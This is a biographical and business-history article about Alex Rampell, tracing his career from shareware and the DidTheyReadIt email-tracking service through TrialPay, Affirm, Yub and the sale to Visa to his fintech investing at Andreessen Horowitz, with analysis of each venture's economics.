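# Alex Rampell: from TrialPay founder to Andreessen Horowitz general partner

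## Early software and the start of TrialPay, 1991–2009

Alex Rampell, an American software entrepreneur and venture capitalist, began selling software as a child. He ran TrialPay, an online advertising and payments company, until Visa bought it in 2015, and he co-founded the consumer lender Affirm. Since October 2015 he has been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. General partners are senior members who decide which companies a firm backs and often sit on those companies' boards. Andreessen Horowitz gives the post only to people who have founded or run companies (Primack, 2015, *Visa exec Alex Rampell joins Andreessen Horowitz as a general partner*).

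### Shareware, email tracking and FraudEliminator

Rampell's first products were shareware, programs that anyone can download and try free before being asked to pay. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of a16z, said when the firm announced Rampell's hiring that Rampell began selling them in 1991, at age 10, and that buyers mailed him paper checks. The best seller was AlwaysOnline (1996), for customers of the dial-up service America Online (AOL), which logged people off when they sat idle. In *AlwaysONline 2.03 Released*, Rampell explained that the program recognized AOL's "timer" warnings and dismissed them before the service could hang up.

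Andreessen wrote that AlwaysOnline sold tens of thousands of copies, paid for Rampell's college education and was banned by AOL. He is the only source for the ban, but the sales have some independent support, though on a smaller scale. According to Harvard Magazine's *Inc.@theCollege* (2000), the $15 program had grossed more than $35,000, or roughly 2,300 copies, by the time Rampell was looking at colleges. If Andreessen's total is right, most of the sales came later. Harvard at the time forbade students to run businesses from their dormitories, so Rampell used a "virtual office" and by 2000 had built Rampell Software into a six-figure enterprise.

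Rampell Software's 2002 press release *AlwaysONline 2.5 for Macintosh* reported more than 500,000 downloads of the program. Even 20,000 sales would have meant a conversion rate (the share of visitors or trial users who buy) of only 4%. The release also offered a free copy of AlwaysONline to anyone who bought Spector, another product the company sold. TrialPay later made much the same kind of offer with other companies' products.

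Spector was monitoring software that secretly recorded everything a person did on a Mac. In 2004, Rampell Software moved further into such monitoring with DidTheyReadIt, an email-tracking service. Rampell's involvement is well documented. He answered a technology journalist's questions about the service under the name Alastair in Loose Wire Blog's *Didtheyreadit’s Response To Privacy Issues Part II*. Institutional Investor's *Fintech's Most Powerful Dealmakers of 2016* (2016) lists the a16z partner as "Alastair (Alex) Rampell".

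DidTheyReadIt cost $50 a year, according to *Did you read my e-mail?*, and customers could track a message by adding the service's domain to the end of the recipient's address. Two Princeton researchers, Edward Felten and Alex Halderman, signed up to find out how it worked. Felten explained in CITP Blog's *New Email Spying Tool* (2004) that the service put an invisible one-pixel image into each message. When the recipient opened the email, the mail program fetched the image from DidTheyReadIt's server, which revealed the time and the reader's network address. The service could infer a location from that address. The server sent the image at about eight bytes per second to keep the connection open while the recipient read. The connection broke when the recipient closed the message, which showed the sender how long the recipient had spent reading it.

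The privacy researcher Lauren Weinstein warned in *Privacy and Security Risks in Rampell's E-Mail Surveillance Service* (2004) that anyone could use the service to work out when a person was at their desk, which mattered most in government and other sensitive offices. Rampell told the journalist that a cap of 750 messages a month would keep spammers away, and that the tracking was invisible because "it is what the market demands". People testing the service had worried about recipients finding out. Felten replied in *Designed for Spying*, on the CITP Blog, that the company could have reported only whether a message had been read, or made the image a visible logo and gained some free advertising, but had chosen to do neither. Rampell's answer supports Felten, since it presents the secrecy as something the company decided to supply because customers wanted it.

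FraudEliminator, founded the same year, was by contrast meant to protect users' privacy. It gave away a browser toolbar that blocked phishing sites, which imitate banks and shops to steal passwords. Rampell had met Chris Dixon, later also an a16z partner, at Harvard in 2002, and according to Institutional Investor, they started the company together. A few months after the launch, a company representative told E-Commerce Times that it had several thousand users and no income. FraudEliminator then merged into SiteAdvisor, Dixon's web-safety company, which the security firm McAfee bought in April 2006.

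The $75 million usually given as the price of that sale was for the merged company. Eckelberry's *Oh, and while we’re on the subject of SiteAdvisor* quotes McAfee's quarterly filing, which gives more exact figures of about $60.8 million in cash to the shareholders, plus $9.3 million for employees and advisers who stayed on for up to two years. Rampell's share is not public.

### How TrialPay worked

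Rampell came away from SiteAdvisor with a question he later described to Institutional Investor: "How do you monetize digital goods that people don't want to pay for?" He had already been thinking about an answer. HeraldNet's *TrialPay lets you take or leave online deals* (2009) reports that in 2004 a friend in marketing made him realize how much companies will spend to acquire a customer. Someone who refuses to pay for software may still buy cat food. If the cat food seller pays the software seller for bringing in that customer, the software seller can give the program away and still earn something. Rampell tried this on his own customers, only about 5% of whom were buying, and said that his conversion rate soon doubled.

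Managing such deals one by one was tedious, and TrialPay, which he founded in 2006 with Terry Angelos, took over the work. The company's term for a deal was an offer: the shopper gets one product free or cheaper by buying or trying another company's product. A transaction went like this:

1. A merchant joined TrialPay and set the minimum average fee it would accept for giving its product away.
2. A shopper reached the checkout, or the end of a free trial, and declined to pay.
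3. The merchant's site showed a list of offers, such as a Netflix trial or a credit card application. TrialPay put at the top the advertisers with the best combination of fee and expected clicks.
4. The shopper completed an offer, and the advertiser paid a bounty for the new customer.
5. TrialPay kept a cut and passed on the rest, and the shopper got the product free.

Advertisers call this arrangement cost per action because they pay only when someone buys, subscribes or signs up. They also bid against one another, so the merchant could receive more than its minimum. TrialPay carried the risk of fraud between the two sides. Rampell said in Digital Transactions' *Startup TrialPay Lets Online Merchants Make Sales out of No Sales* that TrialPay's own share varied widely but came to "a few percentage points at the high end".

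McAfee, which had just bought SiteAdvisor, became one of the merchants. Visitors to its site could get a year of antivirus software, priced at $39.99, for free if they accepted an offer from a company such as Sony, Netflix or Discover Card. The amount McAfee received is not known, but Armando Roggio, who reviewed the service in Practical Ecommerce's *The PeC Review*, guessed that it was close to the retail price. If, for example, an advertiser paid $30 and TrialPay kept 5%, McAfee would receive $28.50, which is $11.49 less than from a sale but $28.50 more than from a visitor who left without buying. If a credit card company paid $50 for the customer, McAfee would receive $47.50, which is more than it would make from a sale. Rampell said this did happen, and that some merchants were "better off not selling" their products.

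A TrialPay manager told Roggio that only about 1% of people who tried software came back to pay for it. At that rate, McAfee could expect ten sales, worth about $400 in total, from 1,000 trials. Ten more people taking the $30 offer would add $285. Some of those ten might have paid full price without the offer, but McAfee would still earn more unless more than about seven of them would have done so.

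Merchants disagreed about where to show TrialPay's offers. The security software company iS3, which sold its Stopzilla program for $39.95, showed them in a pop-up window to people who were abandoning their carts, rather than at the start of checkout, where an offer might have lost it a sale. Its vice president of sales said in Digital Commerce 360's *TrialPay launches as a payment marketing option for retailers* (2007) that iS3 earned revenue from 5% of these people, who would otherwise have left without buying anything.

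Rampell argued in the same article that retailers with thin margins should show offers at the start, because a $20 fee is more than the profit on a $20 product. The comparison is wrong if the shopper still receives the product, because the retailer has to pay for the stock either way, so a $20 fee is worth the same as a $20 sale. If the shopper would have bought the product anyway, the retailer gains only when the fee is higher than the price, whatever the margin. If the shopper would not have bought it, the fee only has to cover the cost of the goods. Nearly any fee covers another copy of a program, which costs almost nothing, but a thin-margin retailer's cost is close to the full price, so the offer is harder to justify. This fits the fact that TrialPay's merchants mostly gave away software and other digital goods.

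### Early results

In late 2007, a little over a year after TrialPay started, Rampell said it had 1,400 merchants, 2.6 million consumers and 10,000 to 15,000 transactions a day, and he expected it to have 10,000 merchants within a year. Early in 2008 TrialPay raised $12.7 million from investors including Index Ventures, and a spokesperson told VentureBeat (2008) that it expected total revenue of more than $20 million that year. By February 2009 the company reported 7,500 merchants, short of Rampell's target, and in December it still gave the figure as "more than 7,500".

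It is unclear what TrialPay counted as a transaction. If 10,000 shoppers a day had each completed an offer with a $20 bounty, advertisers would have paid about $73 million a year. Either most bounties were much smaller, many transactions were not completed offers, or the $20 million left out the merchants' share.

In Successful Software's *TrialPay results*, a small software seller reported that he made only two sales through TrialPay in more than seven months, worth $43.60 in all. His product was PerfectTablePlan, a $29.95 program for planning seating at events. He feared that the words "Get it free" would distract people who were about to pay, so apart from a mention in a newsletter, he showed the offer only to people uninstalling the trial version. Few advertisers would pay as much as $29.95. He set his minimum payment at $25 in rich countries and $20 in poorer ones, then lowered each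 by $5 when nothing sold. His TrialPay page got about one visitor for every ten downloads.

He then looked at TrialPay's showcase customer, Lavasoft, which made the anti-spyware program Ad-Aware and claimed 5,000 extra sales a month. At the list price of $26.95, that would be $1.6 million a year. But Lavasoft also reported 10 million visitors a month, so the offers had added only 0.05 percentage points to its conversion rate. He admitted this comparison was a little unfair, since some of the visitors had probably come for other products. He also doubted the bounties matched the list price.

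The two results can be partly reconciled. At Lavasoft's rate, a seller needs 2,000 visitors for each extra sale, which is easy for a site with millions of visitors but unrealistic for a one-person business. The PerfectTablePlan trial was also a hard test because most people who saw the offer had already decided to remove the program. TrialPay seems to have suited merchants with a very large audience for something free, and by 2009 the largest such audience was people playing games on Facebook.

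### The 2009 dispute over offers in Facebook games

Social games such as Zynga's were free to play, but players who wanted to advance faster needed virtual currency. They could buy it with cash or earn it by completing offers, which firms such as Offerpal and Super Rewards supplied. TrialPay had also entered this market, working quietly with several game developers for about a year before promoting the service at an industry conference, according to Adweek's *TrialPay Offering Virtual Currency Payment Platform for Social and Casual Games*.

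In the autumn of 2009 Michael Arrington, the founder of the technology news site TechCrunch, attacked the whole offers business in a series of articles that began with "Scamville". He alleged that many of the offers were traps. Gawker's *The Secret Shame of Social Networking* reproduced two of his examples. In one, a player took a quiz, gave a mobile number to get the results, and typed in a code that arrived by text message, which subscribed the player to a service at $9.99 a month. In the other, a "free" learning CD with a $10 shipping charge turned out to be a set of CDs, and the company billed $189.95 to anyone who did not send them back. Arrington accused the developers of not caring, and reported in TechCrunch (2009) that one of them had advised colleagues at a conference to let users in free and then "monetize the hell out of them once they're hooked".

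Players got very little in return. Chief Marketer's *History Repeated?* listed what various offers earned in Lunch Money, an Offerpal currency that sold for $9.99 per 100 million units. A mobile quiz earned 7.05 million units, which a player could have bought for about 70 cents. If the quiz carried the usual $9.99 subscription, the first month alone cost fourteen times as much.

Arrington also explained why the worst offers drove out the better ones. A deceptive offer brings in more money per player, so a developer who runs it can buy more advertising, attract more players and outgrow an honest competitor. Meanwhile, some players signed up for a Netflix trial, collected their currency and canceled. Netflix paid less as the quality of these customers fell, and developers replaced the lost income with still more dubious offers. Chief Marketer's *Part 2* pointed out that the offer firms made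 this worse by giving the best positions to whichever offers earned the most. TrialPay ranked its advertisers by much the same rule, so keeping deceptive offers off its list depended on which advertisers it admitted.

Chen, in *Are social gaming offers scamming users?*, agreed that players were having a bad time but doubted that good advertisers would leave. If half the customers cancel, an advertiser who was paying $3 for each can pay $1.50 and carry on. That is a fair point about Netflix's accounts, but honest offers would still lose out, because an advertiser who cuts its price to $1.50 drops down a list that ranks by money. Chen called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which no offer firm could afford to clean up alone, and concluded that only Facebook could force them all to do it.

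Rampell made a similar argument in a guest post that TechCrunch had asked him to write. He called the race for revenue a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but together they ruin it. The shared resource was the trust of players and advertisers. He wrote that many developers disliked "scammy offers" but had to use them to stay competitive.

By then the industry was already pulling back. Zynga dropped offers that asked for mobile numbers, MySpace prohibited hidden renewals, and Offerpal replaced its chief executive, though it would not link the change to the articles. On December 18 TrialPay published a white paper, "Doing Right by the Consumer: Going Beyond Compliance", with five practices for keeping offers fair and seven ways to judge an offer company. In the announcement from TrialPay (2009), Rampell said that Facebook and MySpace deserved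 credit for their new rules, but that companies should "go beyond the bare minimum".

TrialPay stood to gain from stricter rules because its advertisers were mostly well-known brands, and the rules would remove rivals' offers that paid developers more than a Netflix trial could. But Chen, who had no offers to sell, had reached nearly the same conclusion as Rampell. TrialPay claimed in the white paper that it had followed these guidelines since 2006, though people who tried the service had some complaints. VentureBeat's reporter found the sign-up page "hucksterish" in 2008 and gave up for fear of spam. The HeraldNet reviewer got three free products in 2009 and was mostly pleased, but one offer, a trial of the music service eMusic, also pushed an audiobook service and magazine subscriptions. She forgot to cancel within the week and was charged $12.

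## Facebook, local commerce, Affirm and the sale to Visa, 2010–2015

### DealSpot and Facebook Credits

By then Facebook was introducing its own virtual currency, Facebook Credits, which players could spend in many games. In April 2010 it began testing offers from TrialPay and another ad network, Peanut Labs, that let players earn Credits without paying cash (Caoili, *Facebook Credits Tests Offer-Based Ads With TrialPay, Peanut*, 2010).

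In October 2010 TrialPay launched DealSpot, which put offers inside games. Developers had mostly relied on an "offer wall", a list of offers on a separate payment page, which players saw only if they went looking for it. DealSpot showed one deal during play, and the developer could tie it to an event such as reaching a new level. In an example from TrialPay, people playing Sorority Life could buy a Groupon voucher for $25 off a $50 purchase at Gap and also receive some of the game's currency. TrialPay said there were 300 million social game players, of whom only 1 to 3% bought virtual goods. The developer iWin said its offer revenue had more than doubled during some DealSpot promotions.

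Facebook then made Credits compulsory. In January 2011 Liu (2011), in *The Next Step for Facebook Credits*, announced that from July 1 all social games on Facebook's site would have to process payments through Credits, and that developers would keep 70% of the revenue. A second rule mattered more to TrialPay. As Liu explained in *An Update on Facebook Credits and In-Game Offers* (2011), a developer could reward players with virtual currency for dealing with another company only through Facebook's approved offer partners. This was roughly the step that Chen had said only Facebook could take. The rule also protected TrialPay from competitors, since developers could no longer switch to whichever offer firm paid the most. By 2013 TrialPay was Facebook's official partner for all such offers, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Should developers be using offerwalls?*

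In May 2011 Facebook and TrialPay added video advertisements that players could watch to earn Credits. The videos appeared in games and, according to Adweek's *Facebook Deepens Partnership with TrialPay DealSpot to Offer Credits for Watching Videos*, in Facebook's sidebar. One of the first was a 60-second spot for Clorox's Green Works cleaning products, which ran in the games Happy Aquarium and Happy Pets, according to ClickZ's *Clorox Tests Facebook's Video-Ads-for-Credits Platform* (2011). Norris (2011), in *Facebook*, gave the reward as ten cents' worth of Credits, of which the developer would keep seven cents once the player spent them. Such small sums could add up only with a very large audience, but players could not accidentally sign up for a subscription by watching a video.

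TrialPay (2012) reported that its transaction volume had grown sevenfold in 2011 and its traffic fourfold. It did not say how much of this growth came from Facebook, but its other figures suggest that much of it did. Between October 2010 and January 2012, the number of people it had served rose from 70 million to 150 million, while the number of merchants stayed at about 10,000. TrialPay was thus reaching more people through each merchant, which is what would happen if a few Facebook games supplied most of the new users. Its income may have grown much less than sevenfold, particularly if it counted each ten-cent video as a transaction.

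The arrangement lasted about two years. In June 2012 Facebook announced that it would replace Credits with prices in local currencies, because most games had their own virtual currencies. A year later, *Local Currency Payments Breaking Change* (Liú, 2013) told developers that Credits would stop working after September 12, 2013. Facebook would also stop supporting TrialPay's offers itself, so developers who wanted them would have to connect to TrialPay directly. The fees and advertising rules stayed the same, and Facebook still listed TrialPay's offer wall and DealSpot in its guide for game developers. It is unclear whether TrialPay's revenue fell.

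A bigger problem was that players were moving to phones. Terry Angelos, Rampell's co-founder, admitted to PocketGamer.biz that TrialPay was "late to the party". He said it had waited until late 2012 because the early mobile offers were as dubious as the early Facebook ones. He also said that mobile revenue rose 84% in the first quarter of 2013 and doubled between April and May, though it must have started from a small base. TrialPay had also begun letting American players register a payment card and earn rewards in games by using it in ordinary shops. Rampell had been writing about this link between the internet and local shops for three years.

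### Online-to-offline commerce and Yub

In *Online2Offline Commerce*, Rampell (2010) wrote that the average online shopper spent about $1,000 a year online, while the average American earned about $40,000. Most of the other $39,000, after tax, went to local businesses such as restaurants, gyms, hair salons and plumbers. Rampell proposed the name online-to-offline (O2O) commerce for finding and paying for a local service online and then using it in person.

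The $39,000 overstates the market because it includes taxes, and much of the rest goes to things like rent that nobody would buy through Groupon. But even if only a quarter were available, that would be $9,750, almost ten times what the shopper was spending online.

Rampell's second point was that an online shop can trace each sale to the advertisement that led to it, because the customer's browser carries a record from one to the other. A bar cannot, since "the bouncer at the bar isn't examining your iPhone's browsing history". If the customer pays online before going to the bar, the sale becomes traceable. He thought this was why Groupon, which took the payment, had a better business than directories such as Yelp, which sold advertising to local businesses. He added that a yoga studio with empty places can take another customer at almost no cost, much like the software companies that used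 TrialPay.

However, tracing a sale to an advertisement does not show that the advertisement caused it. Some people who buy a half-price yoga class would have paid full price, and the studio loses money on them. TrialPay's merchants had run the same risk.

In the essay, Rampell also predicted that Groupon, which already had a ten-figure valuation, would reach "an 11 figure valuation based on discounted cash flow alone" if it could extend its lead. That would put the present value of its future cash flows at $10 billion or more. Rampell had an interest in Groupon's success, because TrialPay was already testing DealSpot and would launch it two months later with Groupon as a partner.

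Groupon went public in November 2011 at $20 a share, which valued it at nearly $13 billion, so Rampell's forecast came true within fifteen months. But in the last quarter of 2014, Groupon bought back shares at an average price of $7.04, 65% below the IPO price. With the same number of shares as at the IPO, the company would have been worth about $4.5 billion at that price. Rampell was right about the price investors would pay, but by 2014 they no longer seemed to expect the cash flow that the forecast depended on.

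By 2012 Rampell had become more critical of Groupon. In *Service as a SKU*, Rampell (2012) argued that its discounts attracted bargain hunters and that it had to email people deals because few visited the site unprompted. He saw a better opportunity in selling services the way shops sell goods. Retailers give each standard product a code called a stock keeping unit (SKU). He thought customers should likewise be able to buy "1 Unit of Plumber-Fixes-Your-Leaking-Toilet" with one click.

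A company that wanted to do this would need:

- a scheduling system that knew which hours each plumber or dentist had free, as OpenTable does with restaurant tables;
- ratings that people trusted, so that a customer could compare a $100 plumber with a $175 one;
- a site convenient enough that customers came back without discounts or emails;
- business relationships with the people doing the work.

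Rampell thought payment companies were well placed to provide the ratings, because they could see how often customers disputed a charge. Uber was the essay's best example of a company already selling a standard service. But a car ride is unusually easy to standardize, since distance and time account for most of the cost. A plumber may not know what is wrong with a toilet until he has looked at it, so with a fixed price, either he or the customer takes the risk of a difficult job.

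Yub, Rampell's own attempt at O2O, was closer to the 2010 essay. It started inside TrialPay and became a separate company in November 2013, with Rampell as chief executive of both. Yub announced $12 million in funding from TrialPay's investors, including Visa. It tracked purchases in shops without requiring the customer to pay online. In an example from Digital Commerce 360, a shopper finds a 20% discount for Gap on a coupon site, registers a credit card to activate it, and uses that card in a Gap store. Yub recognizes the purchase, the shopper gets her discount, and Gap pays a commission to the coupon site and a percentage to Yub. Rampell said the commission would be about 8% where the average order was $200, or $16 an order.

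This dealt with the tracking problem, but it relied on the discounts that Rampell had criticized a year earlier. Yub had some evidence that its offers brought in new business, since 90% of new customers said they had not planned to shop at the store before seeing the offer. That figure leaves out existing customers, who were the most likely to get a discount on something they would have bought anyway.

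Coupons.com, a digital coupon company, bought Yub within about two months. Andreessen dated the sale to late 2013, but Denne, in *Pre-IPO stock*, put it in January 2014, and Coupons.com accounted for it in the first quarter of that year. Chain Store Age's *Report* (2014) repeated a Wall Street Journal story that gave the price as $30 million, based on a merger document. But Coupons.com's quarterly filing, *10-Q* (2014), gives $10.1 million, paid entirely in shares (1,000,040 at $10.05 each). The filing is the better evidence of what the shares were worth at the time of the sale.

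That was less than the $12 million in funding Yub had just announced. Yub had only $859,000 in cash when Coupons.com took it over, so it had already spent most of the funding, returned it to investors or never received it. The sellers were then lucky, because Coupons.com went public in March 2014 and its shares traded at $32 on the first day, which made the payment worth $32 million. Denne pointed out that the sellers would have to wait six months to cash out.

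### Affirm, Point and TXN

Affirm, which lends shoppers the money for a purchase at checkout, became far larger than anything else Rampell had helped to start. It is hard to establish how much Rampell contributed. In his 2015 announcement, Andreessen called Rampell a co-founder of Affirm "with Max Levchin", who had earlier co-founded PayPal. Andreessen also told Primack that "when Max Levchin does a new company, he does it with Alex". Andreessen's firm was an investor in Affirm and was introducing a new partner, so it had reason to emphasize the connection.

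Other accounts give Rampell less credit or none. Affirm's *Form S-1* (2020), filed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, calls Levchin "our Founder" and dates the company to 2012. *Affirm*, from the venture capital firm Lightspeed, which invested in the company in 2013, names Levchin (chief executive), Jeff Kaditz (chief technology officer) and Nathan Gettings (chief risk officer) as the three founders. The investing app Public lists those three and Rampell as founders.

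Levchin told the story himself, without mentioning Rampell, in a two-part podcast interview. The second part, How I Built This' *Affirm* (2022), covers Affirm and is transcribed in *Affirm* (2026). Levchin recalled trying to buy a car after PayPal went public and being told to pay cash because he had missed credit card payments in college. While looking for a new business, he talked about credit scores with "Nathan", evidently Gettings, who had been head of risk at PayPal. Nathan remarked that PayPal had never used its purchasing data to judge who would repay a loan.

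These accounts can all be true, because "co-founder" has no fixed meaning. The three founders Lightspeed names all had jobs at Affirm, while Rampell was running TrialPay throughout and, for a time, Yub. He probably helped to start Affirm without working there full time. None of the accounts describes what he did or for how long, so there is little basis for crediting him with how Affirm turned out.

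Affirm's first partner, in February 2013, was 1-800-Flowers. According to PaymentsJournal's *PayPal Co-founder Launching Affirm* (2013), Affirm was meant to help merchants keep shoppers who abandoned a purchase at the mobile checkout. TrialPay had used another company's money to win over much the same shopper, while Affirm offered more time to pay. Levchin set aside $100,000 of his own money to fund the first loans and lay awake worrying that it would run out, but hardly anyone wanted a loan at first.

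Affirm charges merchants a fee on each sale and shoppers interest on their loans. When a loan is at 0%, the merchant's fee is generally higher. A partner bank issues most of the loans, and Affirm buys them. Interest ranged from 0% to 30% a year in 2020, according to Fortune's *Online lender Affirm joins year end rush for IPOs* (2020). Affirm does not charge late fees or interest on unpaid interest.

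Suppose a shopper buys a $600 exercise bike and pays over six months. The rates below are made up, but the price is close to Affirm's average transaction of about $620 up to September 2020.

| | Loan at 15% a year | Loan at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's fee | $18 (3%) | $48 (8%) |
| Merchant receives | $582 | $552 |
| Shopper's monthly payment | $104.42 | $100 |
| Shopper pays in total | $626.52 | $600 |
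| Affirm's income | $44.52 | $48 |

Affirm has to pay for borrowed money, staff and bad debts out of that income. If a shopper with the 15% loan never makes a payment, Affirm loses the $582 it sent to the merchant, which is as much as it earns on thirteen good loans. Its profits depend on predicting who will repay. To do this, it uses much of the same data that goes into a credit score and other information, such as what the shopper is buying. If that is not enough, it may ask to see the shopper's bank account.

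The fee is worth paying for a merchant if the sale would not otherwise have happened. Levchin said that one early merchant's volume jumped 30% after it added Affirm's button. Affirm reported in its registration statement that orders paid for with its loans in 2019 were 85% larger than those paid for in other ways. This is weaker evidence, because people are more likely to borrow for expensive items, so the orders might have been larger anyway.

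In the year to June 2020, Affirm had revenue of $509.5 million and a net loss of $112.6 million. It financed $10.7 billion of purchases between July 2016 and September 2020. As of July 2026, its volume for the latest quarter alone was $11.6 billion, up 35% in a year, according to a profile of Levchin published with the transcript in *Affirm*.

Andreessen named two other companies that Rampell had co-founded by 2015. Point was an online real estate marketplace, and TXN combined surveys with data on what people bought. a16z had invested in both, as it had in Affirm. It is unclear how much of the work Rampell did at any of the three companies.

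### The sale to Visa

Visa bought TrialPay in stages. It first invested in 2011, according to Nilson Report's *Visa to Acquire TrialPay*, as part of the $40 million round that TrialPay announced in January 2012. In August 2014 it licensed TrialPay's technology to build into its own system, and a small team from TrialPay joined its staff. PYMNTS's *Visa Cuts License Deal To Boost CRM* reported that TrialPay would remain independent and that Visa had no plans to buy out the other investors. Six months later, on February 27, Visa (2015) announced that it was buying the company, and the deal closed in April.

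TrialPay called its business "transactional advertising": it placed offers around the moment of purchase, and an advertiser paid some or all of the price. Visa handles card payments in shops as well as online, so it had data on far more purchases than TrialPay did. It planned to combine that data with TrialPay's advertising to help merchants send cardholders offers in real time, as TrialPay and Yub had been trying to do with registered cards.

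Visa said TrialPay had about 60 employees, while Andreessen wrote a few months later that it had more than 100. The higher number may date from before the license, when some employees had not yet moved to Visa, or it may include people who had left for other reasons.

Visa did not disclose the price. Primack reported that the deal valued TrialPay at $116 million, of which Visa paid $90 million because it was already a shareholder. The $26 million difference implies that Visa owned about 22% of the company.

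TrialPay had raised about $56 million. Global Venturing's *Visa wins TrialPay* lists rounds of $3.1 million in 2007, $12.7 million in 2008 and $40 million in 2012. The sale price was about twice the total raised, but the investors as a group must have received less than double their money, because founders and employees normally own part of a company too. Those who invested in 2007 probably did well, but most of the money had gone in only about three years before the sale, presumably at a much higher share price.

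The $116 million price is harder to compare with TrialPay's revenue, which a16z put at more than $300 million since the company began. That averages $33 million a year over roughly nine years, so Visa valued TrialPay at about three and a half times its average annual revenue. But a16z did not say whether the $300 million included money that TrialPay passed on to merchants. If it did, and TrialPay kept 10%, its own revenue would have totaled only $30 million, and the price would look generous. If TrialPay kept all $300 million, the price was modest for a company that had reported sevenfold growth in 2011, which suggests that its growth had since slowed.

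Angelos was still a senior vice president at Visa three years later, when the two founders recorded a16z's *The Oral History of TrialPay* (2018). Rampell left within months of the sale but agreed to keep advising Visa. He told Primack that the timing was not ideal, but that senior jobs at great venture firms "don't arrive every day".

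## Financial technology investing at Andreessen Horowitz, 2015–2023

Andreessen Horowitz announced in August 2015 that it had hired Rampell, who started on October 1 as its eighth general partner. He effectively replaced Balaji Srinivasan, who had stepped down to run a bitcoin mining startup. But Primack expected Rampell to focus instead on monetization, or how companies make money from their users. Rampell gave Pinterest as an example. He had invested in it early, and many of his conversations with its chief executive were about how it could earn money.

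a16z said that Rampell's experience of starting and running companies made him well suited to coach founders. In an interview six years later, SALT's *The Future of FinTech*, Rampell added a more commercial reason. Many of the best startups, such as Coinbase, are obvious to every venture firm, so a firm has to persuade the founders to take its money, and it helps if the person asking has done their job.

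Rampell already had ties to Andreessen Horowitz through Chris Dixon and the firm's stakes in Point, TXN and Max Levchin's Affirm. He sat on all three companies' boards, according to American Banker's *Alex Rampell*. The firm invested in these companies before it hired him, so they don't show how well he chose investments for it. By November 2017 he led its fintech investing, according to 20VC's *a16z's Alex Rampell on The Struggle Between Innovation vs Distribution* (2017).

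### Distribution and innovation

Five weeks into the job, Rampell set out his best-known rule in *Distribution vs. Innovation* (2015). He wrote that a contest between a startup and an incumbent comes down to "whether the startup gets distribution before the incumbent gets innovation". Distribution means an established way of reaching customers, and innovation means the startup's new product, which the incumbent can copy or buy.

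His example was TiVo, one of the two companies that introduced the digital video recorder in 1999. Its recorder could pause live television, but the programs came from cable and satellite companies, which already had a box in each customer's home. Rampell thought that if TiVo asked a cable company such as Comcast to distribute its recorder, Comcast would most often build a worse one and still win. Otherwise, it might agree but take most of the money, or it might buy TiVo.

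Even a sale would probably bring a low price. Suppose TiVo earned $4 million a year from Comcast and $6 million from other cable companies. Those companies might not want to buy from a business Comcast owned, so Comcast would ignore the $6 million when deciding what to pay.

Rampell wrote that he had made a mistake at TrialPay in 2006 by dismissing payment processing as a dull commodity and building a more profitable feature to go on top of it. Merchants looked for a payment processor first, so companies like Stripe and Square got the customers and could then build extra features themselves. He advised founders to "go boring" by starting with what customers already want.

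Plaid, a later a16z investment that connects financial apps to their users' bank accounts, fits the rule fairly well. As Fortune (2020) explained, Venmo, Chime, Coinbase and Robinhood all relied on it to let customers sign up instantly with their online banking passwords. Without it, customers would have had to wait a day or more. Plaid built this position before the banks offered a good alternative. In January 2020, Visa agreed to buy it for $5.3 billion. The US Justice Department sued to stop the sale, alleging that Visa wanted to remove a threat to its debit business, and the companies abandoned the deal in January 2021.

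But Plaid still needs the banks' data, much as TiVo needed the cable companies' programs. In September 2025, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan Chase for access to that data.

Affirm does not fit Rampell's rule. Like TrialPay, it added a feature to other companies' checkouts, so the large payment companies should have copied it and won. They did copy it. scuttleblurb (2026), in *[V, MA] The more things change, the more they stay the same*, points out that Visa and Mastercard now supply technology that lets banks and digital wallets offer similar loans. Yet Affirm was still growing quickly in 2026 and issues its own Visa card, so both sides gained, whereas the rule assumes that only one can win.

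### Visa and the cost of a card payment

Rampell gave his fullest account of Visa on the podcast Business Breakdowns, in Colossus' *Visa* (2021). A card payment involves a cardholder, the bank that issued the card, a merchant, the merchant's bank, and a network such as Visa that connects the two banks. Rampell used a $100 purchase with $3 in fees. ByteByteGo's *How does Visa make money?* follows a similar purchase with $2 in fees:

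1. The cardholder pays with a card. The merchant's bank sends a request through Visa to the issuing bank, which checks the account and approves the purchase.
2. The issuing bank keeps $1.75, the interchange fee, and sends $98.25 to the merchant's bank.
3. The merchant's bank keeps $0.25 and pays the merchant $98.

Visa's own fee is small. Spark's *Card Network Economics* puts the network's share of a $100 purchase at 13 to 18 cents. If that comes out of the 25 cents, the merchant's bank keeps 7 to 12 cents.

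Visa sets the interchange rates but stresses that it receives none of the interchange. A high rate still gives banks a reason to issue Visa cards. In its fee schedule, Visa (2025) describes interchange as a transfer between banks to "balance and grow the payment system".

Interchange on debit cards depends on the size of the bank. Rampell told SALT that under the Durbin amendment, part of a 2010 US law, a bank with more than $10 billion in assets gets about 0.05% plus 21 or 22 cents, or 26 to 27 cents on a $100 purchase. Smaller banks are exempt and get about 1.6%, or $1.60. Startups such as Chime therefore issue their cards through small banks. A customer who makes ten $100 purchases a month brings in about $192 a year this way, compared with about $32 at a large bank. Rampell, who generally wanted less regulation, called the exemption a "random stroke of luck" for startups but acknowledged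 that merchants resent paying interchange.

He also expected ordinary software companies to earn money from payments and loans, an idea known as embedded finance. A company that sells booking software to spas already has the spas as customers, so it can process their card payments and lend to them. Rampell said taking 2% of customers' sales could double or triple such a company's revenue. If a heating contractor pays $500 a month for software and takes $50,000 a month in card payments, 2% would add $1,000 to the software company's monthly revenue.

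Card processing alone is unlikely to bring in that much. Processors like Square and Stripe charge up to 2.9% of each sale, according to Spark, and they also charge a few cents per sale. Even at 2.9%, only about $1 of each $100 in sales is left after the issuing bank and the network take their shares. The rest would have to come from lending, where the software company or its partner can lose money.

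### Why Visa is hard to displace

Visa's strength comes from the number of banks it connects. Connecting 1,000 banks to one another directly would take 499,500 separate agreements, whereas each bank needs only one agreement to join a shared network. A competitor starts without the merchants it needs to attract cardholders or the cardholders it needs to attract merchants.

Visa began in 1958 as Bank of America's card program and later became a nonprofit owned by its member banks. In *On Innovation and How Protocol Design Trumps ‘Legal’ Design*, Rampell (2018) wrote that the banks chose this structure to keep the network from taking too much of the money. But Visa became a for-profit company and went public in 2008. Ten years later it was worth $328 billion, more than any bank except JPMorgan. Rampell concluded that the banks should have built a decentralized network that no company could own.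 The change was less of a defeat for the banks than he implied, since they had approved it and received shares in Visa.

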